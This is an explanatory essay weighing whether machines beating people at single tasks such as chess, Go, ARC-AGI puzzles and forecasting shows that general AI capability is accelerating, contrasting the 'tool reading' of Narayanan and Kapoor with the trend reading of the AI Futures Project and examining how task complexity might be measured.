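# Does Superhuman Performance on Single Tasks Show That General AI Capability Is Accelerating?

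## What is in dispute when a machine beats people at a task?

People have always built tools that do some particular thing better than any person can. For some decades these have included artificial intelligence (AI) systems, computer programs that do work people have to think to do. AI systems now beat the best human players at chess and the board game Go, and they solve open problems in research mathematics. People disagree about whether such results show that AI's *general capability* is growing at an increasing rate. General capability is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody built the system for.

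In the simplest version of the dispute, a sceptic is unimpressed when a program beats a champion. A wheel rolls better than any human being and a cup holds water better than a pair of hands, yet nobody expects wheels and cups to become intelligent. An opponent replies that the tasks show a direction, since machines first outdid people at rolling and holding, later at chess, then at Go, and now at mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. The sceptic answers that these machines are still only tools, however many tasks are added to the list.

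In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Se-dol by four games to one. That week, Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* compared the result to handaxes and hoes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that solve more and more of the cognitive tasks that only people used to do. Its examples include the AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Both sides agree that the machines won but differ over what follows from that, partly because each uses some words loosely.

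### Tasks, systems and benchmarks

A *task* is a specified problem with some way of telling success from failure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset. "Recognise the objects in a photograph" describes a problem. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, turns it into a task by fixing which objects count and which answers are right. A program can do very well on these photographs and still fall short at recognising objects in photographs generally. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

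A *narrow system* does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, though these may be complicated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, counts self-driving cars as narrow. Driving takes sight, prediction and control at once, but these skills all serve a single job. By contrast, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term *general-purpose AI* for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Chatbots are a familiar example.

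Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general capability. They compare benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover walks through its arbitrary series of rooms, opens a last door labeled "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. A benchmark is also a finite collection, and somebody chose what went into it, often because the material was easy to get. The objection is strong against reading a single score as a measure of general ability, as many researchers did with scores on ImageNet and on GLUE, a set of English language tests. It is weaker against a comparison over many unrelated tests, though even a large collection is still a sample.

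### How good, and at what cost

"Superhuman" is a still looser term. Netherlands eScience Center's *#demystifyAI series* (2019) uses it to mean only "better than a human", a standard that oxen met thousands of years ago. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, a newsletter essay on AI, applies it to systems that do better than most people, or than most experts. In the strict sense, *superhuman performance* means doing a stated task better than the best people, under stated conditions of time and cost. Establishing it requires measuring at least the quality of the result and its cost.

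The same exam answers can look strong or middling depending on which people they are compared with. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that its model GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A later analysis, described in One Useful Thing, put the model in the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

People more often leave out how much computing a machine used, as the results of OpenAI's o3 model illustrate. In December 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize published o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual logic puzzles that most people find easy and that earlier language models had almost entirely failed. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle and about 172 times the computing.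 The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), or 57 million per puzzle.

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The widely cited figure for o3's larger run, about $3,000 a puzzle, began as an estimate because nobody had disclosed the true cost. Willison (2024), a software blogger, noted that the smaller setting had cost $6,677 for a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or just under $17 each. The larger run used 172 times as much compute, so at the same rate it would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives ARC Prize's first estimate as about $3,400. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and its estimate rose roughly tenfold, to the nearly $30,000 reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could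 cost up to $30,000 per task*. Since December 2025 ARC Prize has used a rate of $80 per million tokens, which puts the larger run's 5.7 billion tokens at $456,000, or $4,560 a puzzle.

On the latest figure, then, o3 cost about 900 times as much as a person. The $3,000 estimate would make it 600 times, and the $30,000 estimate 6,000. The run itself was the same throughout and only the price list changed, which is a good reason to report tokens and minutes next to dollars. (The larger run took 13.8 minutes a puzzle, the smaller one 1.3.)

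By the strict definition, o3 was not superhuman at these puzzles. It did better than the average person who tried them, reaching 91.5% on the public evaluation set in its more expensive setting, while online workers average about 64%. But ARC Prize judged some of the puzzles it missed to be straightforward for humans, and the price was hundreds of times higher. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one in the December test, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% and 53% for it at two settings.

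ARC Prize has since built cost into how it presents results. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly argues for measuring response speed alongside ability, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours.

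### Depth and breadth

Quality and cost both describe performance at a given task, and neither shows how many tasks a system can do. The best-known attempt to separate performance from range is *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper presents a grid. Its rows show performance, or depth, which is how a system compares with people at a task. Its columns show generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks over which the system reaches that standard. Morris and colleagues filled in the grid's examples in September 2023.

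| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | no rating | calculator software | people doing piecework online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
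| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is near the bottom of the narrow column, where performance is highest. The chatbots of 2023 are near the top of the general column. They were far worse at chess than Deep Blue but could do a far wider range of tasks. How well a system performs a task and how many tasks it can do can therefore vary separately.

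A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the 2023 chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them Emerging overall. Under this rule, a single result does not change a general system's rating, however far it exceeds human ability.

The grid does not account for cost. Its percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so the same program could rank quite differently under the two schemes. The grid also treats calculators oddly. A calculator does arithmetic faster than any person, but the grid puts it in the row for things that are not AI and gives it no rating. That is a decision about what to call AI, and it will not persuade someone who thinks of chess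 programs as elaborate calculators.

Breadth is the less developed of the two dimensions. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the test of generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They also divide generality into only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. Five levels are better for studying growth, because with two columns a system can cross the line only once, and gradual widening before or after that does not show.

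### Three claims in one question

To ask whether superhuman performance on single tasks shows that general capability is accelerating is to run together three different claims:

- Machines exceed people at some tasks.
- The range of tasks that a single system can do is widening.
- That widening is speeding up.

Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the next. Suppose engineers build ten machines, each of which beats everybody at one game and can do nothing else. They have shown ten times that machines exceed people at some tasks, but no system's range of tasks has widened. At the end of 2024, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* pointed out a similar limit in real AI systems. One could write a new bedtime story every day and another could beat any human at Go, but no single system could do both.

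A system's range can also widen without any superhuman performance. A chatbot that learns to write essays, then to program, then to give tax advice, each about as well as a beginner, has a growing range but beats no expert. ARC Prize drew a similar distinction between depth and breadth in its commentary on o3. It welcomed the score as a breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar puzzles but declined to call o3 an AGI because the model still failed at some very easy tasks.

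Showing that widening is accelerating requires a further kind of evidence. A system that gains a hundred new tasks every year is widening at a constant rate. *Acceleration* means that the rate itself goes up, say from a hundred tasks a year to two hundred and then four hundred. Detecting it requires measurements at several dates on a scale whose units mean the same thing throughout. A win over a champion at one game on one day does not provide those measurements.

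Fast growth in AI inputs does not settle whether general capability is accelerating either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, this growth produces one step a year, which is linear progress. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

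Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, treat these as separate assumptions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: that AI will not stop at the level of the most capable humans, and that its progress may accelerate once AI automates research. They summarise the evidence for each on its own. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

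The two people arguing about cups and chess agree that machines exceed people at some tasks, but disagree about what this implies for other tasks. The *tool reading* is the view that machines beating people at single tasks are doing what tools have always done. On this view, a win at chess or a new mathematical proof is no more evidence of general capability than a cup's ability to hold water.

The *trend reading* is the view that machines are winning at increasingly complex tasks, and that this is evidence of growing general capability. The whole series of wins matters on this view, especially the *complexity gap*, a loose term for the difference in complexity between the hardest tasks machines win at now and those earlier machines won at.

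## Why would a wheel or a cup beating a person mean nothing?

The tool reading rests on an analogy between AI systems and ordinary tools. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools have always beaten people at the tasks their makers built them for.
2. Nobody infers from this that a tool has general ability.
3. AI systems that win at single tasks are tools in the same sense.
4. So nobody should infer general ability from their wins either.

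Few people would dispute the first premise. Netherlands eScience Center adds dogs, which smell and hear better than people, and writing, which stores what people would otherwise have to remember. The second premise accurately describes how people talk about tools. But the conclusion is about what people *should* infer, so the argument needs the slightly stronger premise that people are right to infer nothing from a tool's win. They are right because what makes a tool win at one task doesn't help with other tasks. For example, a cup holds water because of its shape, which doesn't help with arithmetic.

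The argument therefore depends on the third premise. AI systems are tools "in the same sense" only if whatever explains their wins is just as useless for other tasks. In March 2019 the eScience Center could defend this by pointing to existing AI products, which were superhuman in only one or a few specific respects. AlphaZero, for example, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, would never learn to leave a building when the fire alarm went off. People had also drawn the opposite conclusion before and been wrong. In 1965, after some early successes, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

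### From the cup to the chess program

Whether the third premise holds depends on how the device works. Chess programs have two rows here because engineers have built them in very different ways.

| Device | What does the work | Does it process information? | Who solved the problem? | Cost of turning it to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | its shape and a watertight material | no | the potter | making a different object |
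| Wheel | a round rim turning on an axle | no | the wheelwright | little for another cart, a redesign for most other things |
| Calculator | circuits that carry out arithmetic | yes | the designers | a new program or a new machine |
| Deep Blue | a search through millions of positions a second, scored by rules its engineers wrote | yes | the designers found the method, the machine found the moves | starting almost from scratch |
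| AlphaZero | a neural network that improves by playing against itself | yes | the designers found a way of learning, the program found out how to play | new rules and a new training run |

A cup or a wheel can outperform a person at its task without showing any general ability. The wheel is even fairly versatile, since carts, barrows and trains all use it, yet nobody thinks this makes it generally capable. A calculator processes information and correctly answers calculations that nobody has done before. But its designers already knew how to multiply, and they built into its circuits a procedure that works for every multiplication. Processing information is therefore not enough to make a machine's performance a sign of general ability.

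Deep Blue is a slightly less clear case because its engineers could not have found its moves themselves. But they decided how it should look for them, and nearly everything they built was for chess.

The analogy is weaker for AlphaZero because the program discovered good play by itself, after its designers supplied the rules of the game and a method of learning. Taking on a new task also went from requiring years of engineering to requiring hours of computing. A sceptic can still object that the network AlphaZero trained on chess cannot play Go, and that AlphaZero is therefore just a fast way of making tools that each do one job. This is a fair description, and it fits the distinction that the AI researcher François Chollet draws between skill and intelligence. Even on this description, though, AlphaZero differs from a cup because it can make tools for new tasks.

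### The machines that never became one machine

The tool reading also has a historical precedent, since people built a great many superhuman machines without producing a general one. Milan, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, posted an exchange with Andrew Conner, who imagined somebody in the nineteenth century looking forward to an "artificial general machine". Progress was instead very uneven. Machines dig holes, move earth and bend metal far better than people do. A dishwasher cleans dishes about as well as a person and mainly saves time. Making clothes is hard for machines and still takes mostly human labor. Conner thinks it meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical work.

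Engines came closest to being general, since the same steam engine could drive a loom, a pump or a lathe. But only the power was general, and each job still needed its own mechanism, designed by someone who understood the job.

The industrial record shows that a long series of wins need not add up to one general ability, but it does not rule out that one could, and neither does Conner. He calls the pocket calculator superintelligent at a very limited set of tasks, says that language models have widened that set by many orders of magnitude, and allows that AI may pass people in every domain, perhaps without anybody noticing when it happens. The parallel is also hard to use as evidence for the third premise, because it assumes that AI systems are separate from one another, as looms and excavators were, and the premise was meant to establish exactly that.

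### Tools that build better tools

A common reply to the sceptic is that AI, unlike a cup, can help design its successors. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a 2016 book, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that this isn't new. Engineers already design the next generation of tools with programs that do calculations no person could do. In that sense, superhuman tools have long helped to build better ones, and growth has continued without an abrupt explosion.

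Vinding takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote about the chip maker Intel in 2010. Intel's engineers use computers to design microprocessors, and faster microprocessors make those computers faster. The engineers can then run more detailed simulations, and the design software can take over more work from the hundreds of people on each chip. Despite this direct feedback loop, Naam observed that growth at Intel, Google and most other large technology companies was slowing in percentage terms.

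Vinding's explanation is that relieving one bottleneck exposes another. Suppose half the time between two generations of chips goes into design and half into building the factory. Software that made design instantaneous would double the pace, but improving that software further would add nothing. Similarly, a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. Vinding concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the whole economy can. He grants that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past and that some people expect it to do so again, but recent trends in growth and hardware make him doubtful.

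This is a good argument against taking acceleration for granted, but it has no bearing on whether single systems are becoming able to do a wider range of tasks. Intel's loop also depended on human engineers, and faster chips did not increase their number. If software took over the engineers' part, the loop would no longer have that dependence, which is the difference that matters to people who expect an explosion. Other bottlenecks might still hold it back, but we can't settle that by looking at Intel in 2010.

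Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* goes further and treats the brain itself as a collection of tools, with no special "intelligence thing" behind them. Vinding compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product, a single figure that predicts a great deal but sums up countless activities. Nobody fears that GDP will explode on reaching a certain level. The comparison may well be right, but if a brain is a collection of tools, then some collections of tools have general capability. Calling a machine "only a tool", the simplest slogan of the tool reading, then no longer counts against it.

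### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor developed the tool reading most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

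Narayanan and Kapoor also don't claim that every AI system does just one thing. They accept that getting a computer to do something new takes far less effort than it once did, and they describe progress in computing as a *ladder of generality*, on which each rung reduces that effort further. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made a translation application almost trivial to build.

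They disagree with the trend reading about tasks that developers cannot simulate and in which errors do serious harm. AlphaZero needed only hours to become superhuman at chess because it could lose any number of games against itself without harm. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, gathering data and driving better, but that took more than two decades because each round had to be safe. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two causes of such delay: developers must wait for failures to happen in real use, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Even where no lives are at stake, a general method is only part of a finished product. Social media recommendation systems use quite general learning methods, but the rest of the product can still take on the order of a million lines of code.

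Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at many real-world tasks. They consider chess a misleading example because it rewards fast calculation, and people calculate slowly. In many other areas, they think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible. Most of the remaining error in those areas, in their view, is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves and no forecaster can remove it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

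### Is there a limit near human ability?

The main reply came later in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed people. The group's members agree that some error can't be eliminated but see no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. They point out that there is no single human level, since the best person in a city of a million will usually outdo the best in a village of a hundred. An observer would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020.

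They give a similar answer about cars. Self-driving took two decades because of how much data the systems needed, and that amount can change. No law about driving makes it take that long, since some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project essay, one reader thought that human achievement seems to level off, because Einstein was not obviously far more able than Aristotle or Euler even though the world's population had grown enormously. The reply was that people near a universal limit should bunch together just below it, whereas Einstein was far better at physics than the average person. Another reader added that a human head has to fit through a human pelvis. Any bunching among geniuses may therefore reflect human anatomy, which tells us little about how well a physicist or a forecaster could possibly do.

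Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the objection missed their point because they had rejected a biological view of human ability from the start. They think people's abilities come mostly from tools and training, so the limit can move. Better polling improves election forecasts, and advances in AI will often make the people who use it more capable. They still maintain that forecasting differs from chess, because a trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly all the available information, and more computing adds little.

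This defence makes the claim hard to refute, because if people may use AI, every advance in AI also raises the standard that AI has to beat. A person who copied the machine's answer would always tie with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than the program alone. The original prediction is easier to check, because it allowed the human teams only "simple automated tools".

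### Forecasting as a test case

In the second quarter of 2025, shortly after the prediction appeared, professional forecasters were still well ahead of AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The programs scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual program.

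Other results from 2026 look similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts a 2025 judgement that AI was not close to the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

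The prediction still holds, but only barely. AI forecasters closed nearly all of the gap with the professionals in about a year, but have not clearly passed them. The scores should now stay close to zero if trained people are near the limit of what anyone can forecast, and rise above zero if the AI Futures Project is right. The change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to show which is right. There may also be room for improvement on harder kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash.

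### What the two sides say now

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published in their newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called it correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors. He still thinks a surprising number of tasks are like weather prediction, where chaos limits performance and people are already close to that limit. He expects workers to become something like crane operators, with machines doing the cognitive lifting.

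Narayanan does not expect self-improvement alone to bring superintelligence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, later published in the newsletter, describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the result concerns the agents of mid-2026, but it supports Narayanan's distinction between work that a computer can check, at which AI is strong, and work that takes judgement.

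Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* came to expect slower progress. In November 2025 they joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. According to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, they have since reported that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. The post argues that the most important part of their forecast is how much AI speeds up its own development. They estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point.

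The joint statement also narrows the dispute. In it, the *AI 2027* team agrees that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. They expect progress toward it to be slow, because a system could become that capable only by learning from the real world, not in a laboratory.

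### One device per task

In all the everyday examples, each task has its own device. Whether this is also true of AI has to be checked, and the evidence since 2019 tends to count against it. For example, the developers of the forecasting programs on Metaculus started with the same large language models that people use to write code or summarise documents, then added instructions, data and ways for several models to debate an answer. They did not train a model on the questions it would have to answer. Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind these specialised systems. So whatever makes the specialised systems good at forecasting also works for other tasks, and the third premise, as it stands, is false of them.

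The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about hospitals. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to buy a dedicated system, connect it to its records and train the staff. By 2025, doctors were typing treatment plans into ChatGPT and asking what they had missed, without needing a system built for that purpose. In one study, 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

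Narayanan and Kapoor do not defend the assumption either. In the Asterisk statement they accept that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system, without tuning for each task, may match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks. They deny that this would make the corresponding jobs easy to automate. They now argue mainly from reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he argues, an AI agent can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. High-stakes work without supervision therefore still requires something close to a separate device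 for each task.

A sceptic could also answer that one system may simply contain many tools. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will keep acquiring abilities until it covers the human range, and suggests paying people to record themselves doing a job, then adding the recordings to the next training run. If every new ability had to be added this way, the result would resemble a penknife with a great many blades, each of which does only one thing. A language model differs from such a knife only if learning some tasks also helps it with others it wasn't trained to do, and finding out whether it does takes experiments.

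## What is the complexity gap, and does it show a trend?

People who see a trend list tasks by the date machines beat people at them. They point out that each task is more complex than the one before, and that the intervals have become much shorter. This argument does not depend on experiments on language models.

| Task | Machine and date | Years since the previous row | What people could supply in advance |
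|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a load | the wheel, more than 5,000 years ago | – | the whole solution |
| Arithmetic | electronic computers, 1940s | about 5,000 | a procedure that works for every sum |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | about 50 | the rules and a rough way of scoring positions |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | 19 | the rules and records of human games |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold, 2021 | 5 | examples of known structures |
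| Research mathematics | the Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | 5 | a question nobody had answered |

The last column is the best reason to take the series seriously, because it shows a progression that cups and wheels lack. At each step people supplied less of the solution and the machine supplied more, until nobody knew the answer to the Navier–Stokes question beforehand.

Shah and colleagues similarly observe that computers have long beaten people in very narrow domains such as arithmetic, but that the domains where computers win become more complex as more computation becomes available. They consider Go substantially more challenging than chess and point out that AlphaGo used vastly more computation than Deep Blue.

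### Two meanings of "complexity gap"

People sometimes call this progression a growing complexity gap. The phrase has no standard definition and can mean two different things. One is the difference in complexity between the tasks machines have mastered, such as chess and Go. The other is the margin by which machines beat people at a task, and how that margin changes as tasks get harder.

Machines' lead over people seems to be growing, but it seems to be smaller on harder tasks. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on AI progress, compares multiplication with chess. In one second, the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers than a person could in a lifetime. The chess program Stockfish would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human player ever, but its advantage is much smaller. Shah and colleagues put the best chess program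 of 2024 at 3643 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and Carlsen's peak at 2882. That difference implies that the program would take about 98.8% of the points, though the figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against programs and people against people. A mathematical problem that no person has solved has no human score to compare with.

The margin may be shrinking mainly because the wins are more recent, rather than because the tasks are more complex. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws. Chess programs then took another 27 years to reach a rating of 3643. Machines have been ahead in arithmetic since the 1940s, so that lead has had even longer to grow. A recent win will usually look narrow because people notice it soon after it happens.

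People who see a trend in these achievements rely on the gap in complexity between them. To show that this gap is real, they need a scale of complexity that covers both chess and protein structure.

### Counting positions

Board games seem to offer such a scale, since one can count their legal positions. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides based on a survey of game-playing programs, gives about 10^46 positions for chess and 10^172 for Go.

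Later work made both figures more precise. Tromp (2025), *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, bases its estimate on two million arrangements of chess pieces, drawn at random from a set of 8.7 × 10^45 that includes every legal position. About 5.5% of the sample could arise in a real game. For Go, the exact number has been known since January 2016, and it is about 2.08 × 10^170 according to Chessprogramming wiki's *John Tromp*. Using either these figures or the earlier ones, Go has roughly 10^126 times as many positions as chess.

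The difference between the figures for chess and Go does not measure a complexity gap, as multiplication shows. There are 9 × 10^22 numbers with 23 digits, so there are about 8 × 10^45 ordered pairs of them, close to Hsu's figure for chess. Pairs of 86-digit numbers come to about 8 × 10^171, close to the figure for Go. Yet a program of a few lines can multiply any of these pairs by the method children learn at school. A cheap phone can multiply 1,000-digit numbers, which form about 10^2000 pairs. If the number of possible inputs measured complexity, multiplying these numbers would be far more complex than Go.

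The number of possible inputs determines how long a table of all the answers would be, so it measures a task's difficulty only for a machine that has no better method than looking answers up. Multiplication has a much better method, which works for every pair of numbers.

The number of positions can be a misleading measure of difficulty, even among board games. Heule and Rothkrantz's *Solving games* examines eight games that researchers had *solved*, which means working out the result of perfect play and how to achieve it. Go-moku, a five-in-a-row game, has about 10^105 positions, and Victor Allis solved it in 1994. Awari, an African game of sowing seeds into pits, has only about 10^12, but nobody solved it until 2003.

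Go-moku was easier to solve because a player can keep making threats that the opponent must answer, and a program that follows these threats can ignore almost everything else on the board. Its solution needed to store moves for only 138,790 positions. Awari has no comparable shortcut, and its solution covered about 889 billion positions. Heule and Rothkrantz conclude that whether people can solve a game depends on which shortcuts apply to it.

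Position counts are a somewhat better guide to when programs beat the best human player than to when they solve a game. Checkers has about 10^21 positions, and the program Chinook had overtaken the human champion by 1994, three years before Deep Blue won at chess and 22 years before AlphaGo won at Go. But the program Logistello beat the world champion of Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, in 1997, the same year as Deep Blue's victory, even though chess has about a billion billion times as many positions as Othello.

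### The shortest program

One could measure shortcuts directly by defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that does it, which is close to what mathematicians call *Kolmogorov complexity*. This definition handles the multiplication counterexample, because the program for multiplication is short however many digits the numbers have.

Nobody can compute this length in general. Any working program sets an upper limit, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A program that has run for a year without producing an answer might still produce the right one later.

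The measure also ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to its end. It would need little more than the rules and a few lines of instructions, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The same approach works for Go, which has simpler rules. Perfect Go might therefore count as less complex than perfect chess, whereas the trend reading requires it to be more complex.

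A time limit would remove this problem, because one could in principle test every candidate program and stop each when its time ran out. But the number of candidates doubles with every additional binary digit of length, so the search is hopeless for anything as long as a real chess program. The time limit would also make the answer depend on the computer, since a task would become "simpler" whenever somebody built a faster one.

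Computer scientists usually study how running time grows as a problem gets larger. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what this theory implies for AI, explains why these results are of little use for predicting how actual machines perform. They typically concern exact answers in the worst case, and they leave out how fast the computer is. The travelling salesman problem, for instance, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and the work can grow extremely fast as cities are added. Yet people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

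The essay also responds to the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who expected some mathematical problems to remain so hard for computers that people who work on them would never need to fear for their jobs. It points out that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, and machines had already won at both. If the theory could not predict these wins, it is of little use for placing them on a scale.

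### Hard for whom?

When people call a task complex, they often mean that people find it hard. Human difficulty is the easiest of the measures to apply, since few people become chess masters and fewer prove important theorems. But it is useful for judging machines only if the same tasks are hard for them.

Researchers have doubted for decades that the tasks people find hard are also the ones AI finds hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people struggle to do in their heads, but could not match people at the easy task of marking out every cat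 in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil concludes that difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Our brains have inherited a very long history of seeing, moving and surviving, and these abilities are so good that we barely notice them. Deliberate reasoning is a recent addition, and we do it slowly and badly. The essay on what humans are bad at applies this to multiplication, which seems hard to us because our brains are so poorly suited to it. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple steps, which a phone can do easily but a person would need weeks to finish.

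DeepMind's researchers, writing about AlphaGo's success, described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" She cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who suggested charades as a game that is easy for people but much harder for AI than Go. Charades requires acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking. Chess is harder for people than arithmetic, and Go is harder still, but Mitchell thinks we are too unaware of our own thinking to know whether the same order holds for machines.

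### The flooded landscape

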